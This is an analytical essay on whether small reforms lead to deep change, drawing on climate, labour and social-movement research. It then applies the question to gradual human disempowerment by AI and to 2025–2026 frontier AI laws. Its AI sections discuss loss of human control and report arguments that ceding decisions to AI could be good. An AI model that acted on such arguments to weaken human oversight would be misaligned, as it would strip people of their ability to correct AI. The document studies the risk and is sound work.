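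Weick also borrows a fable about counting 1,000 sheets of paper amid interruptions. Someone who counts them in a single run can lose a count of 999. With stacks of 100, an interruption means recounting at most nine stacks and 99 loose sheets, or 108 items. Making stacks of ten first, then combining those into hundreds, reduces this to 27. Small wins are supposed to protect progress in the same way, so that a change of government destroys only the unfinished part. But this works only if finished steps stay in place, and governments have repealed carbon prices that were already in force.

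One of Weick's examples is the US Environmental Protection Agency. William Ruckelshaus, its first head, had a mandate to clean up every part of the environment. He put most of that mandate aside and, on the agency's first day, announced five lawsuits against major cities under an obscure 80-year-old water pollution law. Quick progress led to a long series of successes.

Weick's examples are nearly all successes, so they don't show how often small wins fail to lead to larger changes. He also warns that small wins rarely form a planned sequence, because each one changes the conditions for the next. They tend to be scattered and to share only a general direction. Someone who wants a particular deep change therefore needs another way to tell which small steps lead towards it.

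### Steps that are hard to reverse and easy to extend

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems*, suggest a way of choosing such steps for climate change. They call a problem "super wicked" when time is running out, the people trying to solve it also cause it, no central authority can deal with it, and governments keep putting off the costs. They advise against tackling such a problem with one sweeping reform. It usually fails to win enough support, and if it does pass, the sudden change may provoke so much resistance that the policy collapses. They prefer a modest measure that sets off a longer process, and they ask three things about it:

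1. What will make it hard to reverse immediately?
2. What will make support grow among the people it already covers?
3. What will extend it to more people?

In their scheme, a policy must gain support and cover more people or organizations over time. Making it hard to reverse from the start helps, but only by giving it time to do so. Coverage can spread when companies that have to obey a rule want their competitors to obey it too. In a summary from IPPA, an association of policy researchers, Cashore describes the aim as finding levers that are "easy to pull" but "hard to reverse".

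Their most detailed example of such a step is the tax exemption that the United States gave prepaid hospital plans in the 1930s. Members liked the benefit, which made it difficult to remove. Employers, hospitals and doctors learned to work with private insurance, colleges trained people to administer it, and employees without cover began to ask for it. Membership of the Blue Cross plans grew from 600,000 in 1937 to about 6 million in 1940 and more than 15 million in 1945. But each stage made it harder to introduce health care for everyone, so a step that is hard to reverse and easy to extend can still lead away from the deep change reformers want.

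British Columbia's carbon tax, which Levin and colleagues present as promising, is a partial test of their advice. The Canadian province introduced it in 2008 at $10 a tonne, with a rise of $5 each year. It used the revenue to cut other taxes, which pleased businesses, and shared some of it with towns and school boards that had committed to carbon neutrality, so these groups would lose money if the tax ended. The tax lasted much longer than Australia's two-year carbon price, but the province still abolished it for consumers in 2025.

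### Deep change first

A system's goal determines what people in it count as success. If an agriculture ministry were judged on clean rivers instead of tonnes of grain, its officials would have reason to revise subsidies, farm advice and research budgets without a separate campaign for each. Under the old goal, reformers have to fight for each of those changes and then keep defending it, because the system still favours grain production. This is the best argument for starting with the deep change, and the disappointing attempt to make European farm policy greener is consistent with it.

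Some of Weick's own evidence fits it too. Ruckelshaus could win his lawsuits only after the government had created an agency with a broad new mandate. Weick also cites Samuel Hollander's study of five DuPont rayon plants between 1929 and 1960, where minor technical changes, such as using forklift trucks, accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in production costs. But ten to fifteen years after a major change, the number of minor improvements had dropped almost to zero. Weick concludes that minor innovations may depend on earlier major ones. Factories are only an analogy for political systems, but the finding suggests that small steps can run out until someone makes a larger change.

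A related argument is that small reforms strengthen the system they are meant to correct. *Civil Justice and Abolition*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes how American police reforms such as better training and body cameras have often come with more money for the police. A growing number of legal scholars therefore doubt such reforms and call for transformation or abolition instead. A larger budget gives the existing institution more resources to resist deeper change, though it doesn't prove that the reform prevented that change.

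The main objection to starting with a deep change is that it's difficult. Levin and colleagues point out that officials can lower a speed limit from 60 to 55 miles an hour far more easily than they can change the goals of transport policy, because those goals rest on social norms. Some norms, such as the acceptance of slavery, took decades or centuries to change. A sudden large reform may also last only until the next election. A government may announce a goal that nobody acts on, so a reformer who starts with a deep change still has to check whether budgets and instructions change afterwards.

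### Reforms that shift power

André Gorz, an Austrian-French social theorist, looked for a way between taking small steps first and making a deep change at once. *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution* (Engler and Engler, 2021) traces his idea of "non-reformist reforms" to a book on labour strategy that he published in 1964. Gorz disagreed with social democrats who thought that elections and parliamentary deals could repair capitalism. He also criticised revolutionaries who refused improvements because they feared that better conditions would make the system bearable. He accepted that the system could absorb a movement in this way, but thought that refusing every partial gain would leave the movement isolated and no closer to power.

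His solution was to choose reforms that increase workers' power to win the next one. The standard example is giving workers more control over how their workplace runs. How people win a reform also matters. A raise of a dollar an hour won through a hard strike leaves workers better organised and more confident than the same raise from a generous employer. Engler and Engler give a modern example, health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job. Employees could then confront an employer without risking their insurance, and unions could bargain for other things.

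Gorz warned that any such gain could lose its content unless the movement quickly used its new strength to demand more. Engler and Engler describe this happening when supporters go home after a victory, politicians take the credit, and talented organisers take jobs in the agencies that administer the reform. The movement can lose pressure and capacity in these ways even if the reform works well.

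Gorz's criterion is hard to apply in advance. He thought a programme to build 500,000 homes could either strengthen or weaken capitalism, depending partly on whether the state expropriated the land and built the homes as a public service. Ahmed, in *The Demand for Transparency as Non-Reformist Reform*, similarly argues that how people pursue a demand for openness matters as much as its content. Some critics go further and say that only the struggle changes anything, so looking for the right reform is a mistake. Akbar (2023), in *Non-Reformist Reforms and Struggles over Life, Death, and Democracy*, applies the idea of non-reformist reform to today's American left-wing movements. The arguments in this literature rest on theory and selected struggles, and do not compare the later success of movements that chose power-shifting reforms with that of movements that chose other reforms.

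People who reject Gorz's politics can still use his criterion. A government that wanted competitive markets could ask whether a first reform would strengthen the people who stand to gain from the second. By that test, freeing oil exports while controlling prices at home would have been a poor choice. But a group strengthened by the first reform may use its power for other purposes, or later decide that it has gained enough.

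### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

A movement can pursue both at once, with one group demanding deep change while another negotiates a small step. The radical demand may make the small step look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. In a negative radical flank effect, the public's dislike of the radicals spreads to the moderates.

An early study by Herbert Haines, described in the online activism magazine Waging Nonviolence (2022), covered seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. It found that moderate groups raised more money from donations as others grew more radical. It is hard to tell cause from effect in such histories, because a group may turn to drastic tactics after seeing moderates attract more support.

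*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem with two experiments on 2,772 people in all. Participants read about one activist group, whose agenda and tactics varied at random, and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics such as blocking traffic and pouring blood over meat trucks raised average support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, which used a different scale, radical tactics raised it from 69.3 to 73.2. Each gain was about 0.14 standard deviations.

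In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates. A radical agenda, such as ending all consumption of animals, had no clear effect on support for the moderates. Because the moderates' gain came from the contrast in tactics, the result weakens the case that demanding a deep change will by itself make a small one more acceptable. Participants also read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which favoured a contrast.

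Later experiments disagree about whether moderates gain:

- In France, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no gain among 8,001 people. Extreme protests also lowered support for climate policies, and more extreme actions lowered it further.
- In Austria, *They’re going too far* found a gain among 1,407 people, but only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals.
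- Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found a gain in a British experiment but not in an American one.

Extreme protest can also hurt the cause itself. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg and colleagues, 2020) found that it reduced support for a movement's central cause in five of six experiments. But Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a study in which extreme protests hurt the groups responsible but may have raised concern about climate change. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, a 2025 review of research on radical flanks by Chamberlain and Madsen found both positive and negative effects, with harm to moderates more likely when radicals use violence.

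The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* cites British polls from before and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. But the fund finances climate activism, and the polls had no comparison group of people who missed the protests. Even if the protests did raise support for an organisation, that is still several steps from passing a law, so a reformer shouldn't count on radicals to make a small measure succeed.

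### A worked example with a deadline

Suppose reformers have N periods left before a problem becomes irreversible. If they try for the deep change directly, they have a 10 percent chance of success in each period, so their chance of succeeding by the deadline is

1 − 0.9^N

They could instead spend the first period on a small step that raises the chance to 15 percent in each later period. Their overall chance would then be

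1 − 0.85^(N − 1)

If the small step absorbs pressure and lowers the chance to 7 percent, 0.93 replaces 0.85. The last column of the table applies only if the reformers can carry out a helpful small step and attempt the deep change at full strength in the same period.

| Periods left | Direct attempts | Small step first, chance rises to 15% | Small step first, chance falls to 7% | Helpful step and direct attempt together |
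|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 27.8% | 13.5% | 35.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 47.8% | 25.2% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 76.8% | 48.0% | 79.2% |

With two periods left, attempting the deep change directly is better than taking the small step first, because too little time remains to use the improved odds. With three periods left, the two options are nearly equal, and with more than three, the small step is better. With two periods left, the small step would be worth taking only if it raised each attempt's chance of success to more than 19 percent. With five left, the threshold is about 12.3 percent.

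Reformers seldom know whether a small step will open the way to a deeper change or absorb the pressure for it. If these are the only two possibilities and their effects are those in the table, reformers with five periods left should take the step only if they think it at least 70 percent likely to open the way. With ten periods left, 60 percent is enough. A longer deadline therefore makes a small step safer, but it doesn't justify a step that will probably absorb the pressure.

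Doing both at once looks best in the table, but that result assumes that neither effort takes anything from the other. If divided attention halves the chance of the deep change to 5 percent and makes the small step take two periods, the overall chance with five periods left is 44.6 percent, which is better than direct attempts alone but worse than taking the small step first. A simultaneous attempt also doesn't protect against absorption. If the step lowers later chances to 7 percent, the total is only 32.7 percent even with a full-strength attempt in the first period, compared with 41 percent for direct attempts throughout.

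The chance of success can also vary with events. After an election or scandal, a direct attempt might have a 30 percent chance of success for one period before the chance returns to 10 percent. With five periods left, the reformers should make the direct attempt first and turn to the small step only if it fails. This gives them a 57 percent chance overall, compared with 47.8 percent if they start with the small step.

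The small step may also have value of its own, apart from its effect on the deep change. Suppose the deep change is worth 100 units and the small step is worth s units, which people keep whatever happens later. With five periods left, a small step that lowers the chance of the deep change to 7 percent in each later period is still the better choice if s is more than about 16. A filter that makes water safe might easily be worth that much, but a public pledge that changes nothing would not.

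A small step can also delay the point of no return, but the same absorbing step would have to extend the deadline from five periods to nine to match direct attempts. With two periods left, direct attempts lead by 19 percent to 15, but the lead disappears if later governments reverse more than about a fifth of the changes made directly and none of those that followed a small step. Levin and colleagues would expect some difference in how long the changes last, though they don't estimate its size.

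### Questions for judging a measure beforehand

Nobody knows the real probabilities for a carbon tax or a new farm law, but reformers can look for features that make a small step more likely to raise the chance of deep change than to lower it. The evidence is better for some of these features than for others.

| Question | Promising answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the next step? | The main winners from the small step would also gain from the deep change | Moderate. Post-communist reform and California's climate law fit, but nobody has measured the winners' influence well |
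| Will the remaining problem stay visible? | Someone measures and publishes what the step leaves unsolved | Good for public opinion, where experiments restored support by stating how little a measure would do. Weak for actual reform, which disasters don't reliably bring about |
| Does the measure include review and tightening? | It sets dates for review and makes stricter rules easy to adopt | Suggestive. It comes from a few histories, above all the Montreal Protocol |
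| What capacity does it create? | Officials gain data, staff and skills that the deep change will need | Moderate. It includes interviews about emissions trading and a comparison of DuPont plants |
| How hard is it to reverse? | Officials can correct mistakes, but opponents can't easily repeal what works | Weak. Theory favours both flexibility and durability, and the histories are mixed |
| How much time is left? | There is time for the step to take effect and for several later attempts | The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are guesses |

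Whether supporters of a small first step will also support the next one depends on what the next step is. Levin and colleagues note that BP and Shell supported emissions trading early on but later lobbied the British government against European fuel rules that would have penalised oil from tar sands.

Adding up the answers would be misleading, because one bad answer can outweigh several good ones. The American tax exemption for hospital plans created administrative skill, spread quickly and was hard to reverse, but many of the people who gained from it had reason to oppose a public system. To test the whole list better, researchers could rate a large sample of early measures, including forgotten ones, using only what people knew at the time, and then check which led to deeper reform.

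The questions can improve a measure such as the fertiliser charge, which a government might introduce while its subsidies still reward maximum output. If the revenue went to the farmers' association, the association would lose income whenever farmers used less fertiliser, so the government should spend the money on helping farmers switch methods. It should publish pollution readings for each river, so that nobody mistakes the charge for a solution, and keep records of fertiliser use to help it redesign the subsidies later. The law should set a date for reviewing the subsidies as well as the charge, because reviewing the charge alone could limit the debate to how high it should be. If a lake downstream is likely to turn permanently cloudy within two harvests, the government should try to change the subsidies now and add the charge only if it won't delay that attempt.

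## Shallow and deep measures against structural AI risk

Artificial intelligence could do harm that no one could trace to one person's mistake or bad intentions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this structural risk. At the time, analysts usually sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, such as political deepfakes, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in a chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back, at the pressures on those people and machines.

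One of their examples is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Different engineers under the same pressure might have made the same choice.

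AI can also create such pressures. If it helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the country that owned them might feel compelled to strike first in a crisis, even if every AI system worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Because a single company or government that holds back may barely lower the risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend shared norms and institutions.

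### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the most far-reaching structural risk. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of the American economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

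If AI did most of this work better or more cheaply, these systems would lose their second reason to serve people, and the first would weaken. Firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that didn't. Governments that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to educate or consult their citizens, as is the case in some states that depend on oil revenue. Machines could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems could also create and spread ideas that didn't benefit the people who held them. All of this could happen without an AI system that seeks power, because companies, officials and customers would only be following their own incentives.

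The three systems could then make one another worse. Companies that profited from AI could spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting laws and attitudes would increase their profits. Repairing one system could also weaken another. If a government supported people who had lost their wages, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, meaning that the burden moves from the economy to the state, not that people rely on a quick fix.

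In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide little. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food, and humanity might die out.

### Objections to the thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes many mechanisms but rarely estimates how strong they are. A commenter on the LessWrong version reasonably asked for more concrete scenarios. The example of oil states is among the paper's more concrete evidence, but it has exceptions. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can stay accountable without depending mainly on its citizens' work. This also suggests that institutions built before the new revenue arrives may survive it.

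Another objection, made in the Alignment Forum essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that people would still own companies and other assets after wages had disappeared. Income from AI would go to those owners, and the likely result would be extreme power for a few people while the rest lost theirs. The essay offers a guess that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what their owners want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a counterexample to the idea that ownership protects power, since it lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. For someone who owns no shares, though, everyone losing power would look much like a few people holding it all, and both are structural risks.

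Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post by Kulveit (2025), noted that people generally don't regard the aristocracy's decline as bad, and suggested that a peaceful, gradual loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The comparison has limits, because aristocrats lost power to other people, under laws that still protected them. The Alignment Forum essay makes the related point that people may be wrong to withhold decisions from AI systems that would decide better and in people's interests.

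Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only reinforcing feedback. Societies reflect on what is happening to them, and people who lose their jobs or influence may organise, vote and strike. Such balancing feedback could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues expect growing economic power to help companies overcome this resistance. Jedlička relies mainly on historical analogies, and neither side shows which feedback would be stronger.

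The essay also argues that much of the work can wait, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. This holds only if people can still act by the time they understand the problem.

### Measures at each depth

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy. They want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, and governments to limit AI's influence through taxes and required human oversight. They also suggest strengthening people's influence, for example with faster and more representative democratic procedures or AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests. Finally, they call for basic research on how a whole society of people and AI systems could continue to serve human ends. They don't test these proposals, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

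The table sorts some of these measures and several others by depth.

| Measure | What it changes | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fines for breaking AI rules | A number | Parameters |
| A lower company size at which the rules apply | A number | Parameters |
| Liability for harm that an AI system causes | Strength of a balancing feedback | Feedbacks |
| A tax on AI revenue that rises as wages lose their share of income | Strength of a balancing feedback | Feedbacks |
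| Public disclosure of where organisations use AI | Information flows | Design |
| Independent audits with published results | Information flows | Design |
| Decisions that only a person may make | Rules | Design |
| A right to challenge an AI decision before a person | Rules | Design |
| A citizens' body that can change the rules on AI | Power to change the structure | Design |
| Companies that aim for something other than users' attention | Goals | Intent |
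| Governments that judge progress by people's influence as well as output | Goals | Intent |

Liability is a legal rule, so introducing it is arguably a change of design. Once in place, it works as a feedback, because harm raises a company's costs and the higher costs make the company more careful. Raising a cap on damages strengthens that feedback. Liability deals better with accidents than with structural harm. If 1,000 firms each replace 50 employees with software, 50,000 people lose their jobs, but a court may find that no firm wronged anyone.

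A tax can belong to either of the shallow groups. A fixed rate of 10 percent is a parameter. A tax that responds to displacement could follow a formula such as

tax rate = 2 × (60 − L)

where L is labour's share of national income in percent and the rate is zero if L is 60 or more. The rate would be 10 percent when labour's share had fallen to 55, and 20 percent when it had fallen to 50, which makes the tax a balancing feedback.

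*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, and argues that governments must pass it before they lose their reason to care about citizens who no longer work. But the tax could make the underlying problem worse, because the more a government earns from AI, the less it depends on its citizens, which is how Kulveit and colleagues expect accountability to fail. Paying the revenue directly to citizens under a law that ministers can't easily change would reduce this danger. The tax would then be part of a deeper change, because the law would limit ministers' power over the money.

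Audits are also hard to classify. An audit that only the company sees barely changes who knows what, and one that stops a product's release when it finds a fault also works as a feedback. The table puts published audits under design because they give outsiders information to act on. A new mission statement counts as a change of intent only if the company changes its budgets and bonuses to match.

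### Leverage points in the study of AI

Nabavi and Browne (2023), in *Leverage zones in Responsible AI*, adapted Meadows' list of twelve leverage points for people who build and govern AI. They grouped the points into four zones, called parameter, process, pathway and purpose, which correspond to the parameters, feedbacks, design and intent used for other systems. They added a fifth P, for problem, to remind users to ask how deep the problem lies.

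Nabavi and Browne give the example of a social media company whose AI spreads misinformation and extremism. Engineers could adjust the algorithm (parameter), or managers could recruit more varied teams that question one another's assumptions (process). The company could set up a review board (pathway), or aim for social cohesion instead of maximum engagement (purpose). Nabavi and Browne cite Polis, which looks for points of consensus among its users, as a platform with a different purpose. They doubt that a profit-making company would support changes that threaten its revenue, so a better algorithm may leave the business model as it was.

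Nabavi and Browne also warn that technical fixes can distract developers from root causes, and they cite critics who consider some companies' fairness tools a way to avoid regulation. Both are claims of absorption, but they don't test them. They produced no data, and they note the lack of long-term experiments on whether thinking about leverage points leads to better policy. Their framework can help people notice depths they have neglected, but it doesn't predict whether changing one zone will change another.

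In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster (2025) used the four zones to sort the academic literature and found four common barriers to responsible AI: a belief that technology is neutral, employees' lack of power to act, the division of work among many hands, and organisational culture. These barriers occur across all four zones, whereas technical remedies, such as software that detects bias, reach only parameters and processes. In one study Ruster cites, software engineers readily identified ethical problems but often lacked the power to resolve them, and some feared losing their income or their visas. Another checklist wouldn't give them that power. Ruster's mapping doesn't measure how well remedies in the deeper zones work.

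Other writers use the idea more loosely. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) names open data practices, broad consultation and regular audits as leverage points that can bring improvement without radical measures. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues, by contrast, that people and companies will work around any single measure, so governments need several kinds at once. According to *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), early rules can lock AI into a course that is hard to correct with later rules, so lawmakers should provide for revision from the start. The histories of the Montreal Protocol and American cigarette warnings make this last claim plausible, but they don't show how often it holds for AI.

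### A candidate chain

Counting how many decisions AI makes might be a politically easy place to start, because it doesn't forbid anything. The figures could lead to public reports, and the reports to a threshold that triggers an official review. These reviews could then lead to legal rights that keep people involved in important decisions.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Officials can measure AI's share of decisions | Conjectural for institutions |
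| Measurement leads to public reporting | Some evidence |
| Reporting leads to thresholds that trigger review | Conjectural for AI, with parallels in environmental policy |
| Reviews lead to legal rights | Conjectural |
| Legal rights preserve people's actual influence | Conjectural, with reasons for doubt |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, but this requires a definition of "make". Suppose a bank's software recommends an answer to each of 10,000 loan applications, and loan officers sign every decision and follow the recommendation 9,900 times. AI makes none of the decisions if the bank counts signatures, and 99 percent if it counts agreement. The bank could learn more by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases. If officers then reached the same answer as the software 90 percent of the time, seeing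 the recommendation would be changing about 9 percent of decisions. A company that could choose among these methods would probably count signatures.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in real conversations between people and AI models, such as cases where a user comes away with a distorted picture of reality. It treats deference to AI as harmless unless it has such effects, which is a useful reason not to count every accepted recommendation as a loss of human influence. But the study concerns individual users, so it doesn't show that officials could measure AI's influence on the decisions of a bank or a ministry.

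There is better evidence that governments can report on their use of AI. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes workshops about a municipality's algorithm register, a record of the automated systems the municipality uses. Participants discussed what they expected from the register and marked up a map of the system around it. A register lists systems and doesn't count their decisions, but a city could publish such a count there. Measurement wouldn't oblige anyone to publish, so this link still needs a law or a willing government.

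The step from reports to review thresholds has parallels in environmental policy. Regular scientific assessments helped governments tighten the Montreal Protocol, and data from individual companies helped officials run Europe's emissions trading. For AI, Kulveit and colleagues list where the critical thresholds lie among the open questions.

A threshold may also give little warning. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model, describes two ways machines can displace workers. Firms that use both people and machines can gradually reduce their human share. But where some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can put all the human firms out of business at once. Suppose a human firm makes a product for 100, while a machine firm's cost starts at 150 and falls by 10 percent a year. The machine firm sells nothing for three years, but in the fourth its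 cost drops to about 98, and all the customers who care only about price switch to it. A review that began when AI's share of output reached 30 percent would come too late, so officials would also need to track the difference in cost between the two kinds of firm.

We can only guess whether reviews would lead to legal rights, and one such right appeared without the earlier links in the chain. Since 2018, European data protection law has restricted decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely solely on automated processing. Lawmakers didn't need to know AI's share of decisions first. Measuring that share might still help extend the right to cases like the bank's, where a person signs but rarely disagrees.

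The last link is the weakest, because a right to a human decision has little value if the person deciding no longer knows how. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that delegating to AI erodes people's skills until they can't contest its decisions. This is an argument rather than a finding, but the insurance branch whose staff never learned to handle difficult claims has a similar problem. A law could require officials to decide some cases without software so they keep the skill.

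Even if every link in this chain held, it would only weakly support the idea that shallow changes open the way to deep ones. The threshold's value is the only parameter in the chain. Measurement, reporting and legal rights all belong to design, so the chain mostly runs from milder to stronger changes in design. It reaches intent only if companies and governments come to treat people's participation as a goal and not just a legal requirement.

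### Why this case may be harder than climate policy

Climate change has no single culprit either, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe include it among the harms that nobody intends. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so a government can count the tonnes and charge for them. Influence has no such unit, because the same software may help one official think and do another's thinking for them. Kulveit and colleagues consider telling these cases apart an open research problem.

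Gradual loss of control over AI has no single defining event, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Climate change is also gradual, but floods and heatwaves draw attention to it. The early symptoms of losing control over AI might even be pleasant, since the economy could grow and public services improve while people's influence shrank. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go undetected until people had already ceded their authority.

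Strict climate rules became cheaper to obey as clean energy spread, but rules that keep people involved in decisions may make organisations give up more as AI improves, because the AI alternative becomes better or cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to evade such rules more as this loss grows. If only one country enforced them, it might also fall behind its rivals.

The most serious difference from climate change may be that AI could weaken the people with most reason to demand reform. Software that can do a worker's job might take away the worker's ability to strike, which a hotter climate doesn't do. Taxpayers and soldiers would also have less to bargain with if they became less necessary.

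This affects the choice of a first step. In the earlier example of reform under a deadline, each direct attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, and a small step taken first multiplied the later chances by 1.5. Now suppose that each period's chance is also only a fraction d of the one before, because the reformers are losing bargaining power. If m is the factor by which the small step improves their chances, taking it first can be the better choice only if

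m × d > 1

Otherwise the first attempt after the small step is no more likely to succeed than an immediate attempt, the second is no more likely to succeed than a second direct attempt, and so on. With m at 1.5, d has to be more than two thirds, so reformers who lose more than a third of their chance each period should attempt the deep change at once, however distant the deadline. Even if d is 0.7, with five periods remaining, direct attempts have a 25.0 percent chance overall, compared with 24.2 percent if the small step comes first. Without the loss of bargaining power, the small step was the better choice.

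A small step could instead protect the reformers' bargaining power. Suppose the step takes one period, during which their chance of success falls from 10 to 7 percent, and then prevents further decline without winning new support.

| Periods left | Direct attempts, chance falls by 30% each period | Protective step first, chance stays at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| 10 | 28.4% | 48.0% |

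With ten periods left, the protective step is far better. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps as important intermediate steps. A rule that reserves some decisions for people could be such a step if it keeps them skilled and hard to replace while they press for a more lasting solution.

All this depends on d, which could also be greater than 1. Job losses might anger voters and bring them together while their votes still count, as Jedlička's argument suggests, and AI might help them organise. Reformers would then gain strength by waiting. Governments could look for early signs of whether reformers are gaining or losing strength by tracking how much of their revenue comes from wages and how often strikes succeed.

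## Whether the first AI rules are leading to stronger ones

Another sign of reformers' strength is the laws they pass. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three American states enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the companies that develop them. Over roughly the same period, the European Union postponed part of its AI Act, and members of Congress tried several times to override the states. This record is too short to show a whole chain of leverage, but long enough to check some of its links.

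### Three state laws and an earlier veto

The strictest proposal came first. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required yearly outside audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favoured transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and an incident-reporting system. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, put much of this into a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

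| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, register with the state, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar transparency duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

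New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's SB 53 became law. That version barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a rewrite that adopted much of California's text, and her office announced that the law built on California's framework. The rewrite dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. It kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and added an office to oversee developers.

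California's law therefore influenced New York's, but partly by leading New York to weaken a stricter bill to California's level. Without California's law, New York might have had a stronger law, or none if Hochul had vetoed the original bill.

The link to Illinois is less clear. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together because all of them cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois added audits, and in July 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law as the first in any state to require them every year. But SB 1047 had already included yearly audits, so Illinois revived an older idea. Illinois lawmakers can't have learned much from SB 53 in practice, because that law had been in force for only about six months.

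In that time, other states could at least draw on SB 53, a text that a governor had signed and some companies had accepted. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says the company played a key role in SB 53 and other state laws, and argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. He said this while defending Anthropic against criticism, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If his account is accurate, support from a company that the laws regulate may help explain why those laws spread so quickly.

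All three laws mainly change information flows and rules, which are part of a system's design. They provide evidence about whether milder design changes lead to stronger ones, but little evidence about whether a change in parameters or feedbacks can do so.

### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores people's credit. Companies have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. Many of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products such as machinery were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both new dates.

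The European Commission had argued that companies couldn't comply properly until technical standards were ready. That suggests the delay came from a lack of capacity, which more time could fix. The delay also shows that a law can be weakened before it has produced any of the benefits that might lead people to defend it. Companies that had prepared early lost part of their advantage over those that had waited.

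The same amendment made another part of the Act stricter by banning AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. So lawmakers were able to agree on a narrow ban on practices with obvious victims while postponing broad duties whose benefits are harder to see.

### The federal attempts to override the states

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no national safety rules for frontier models in exchange. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

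The proposals of 2026 offered more in return for overriding the states:

- A House draft in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, although one of its two sponsors was Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.
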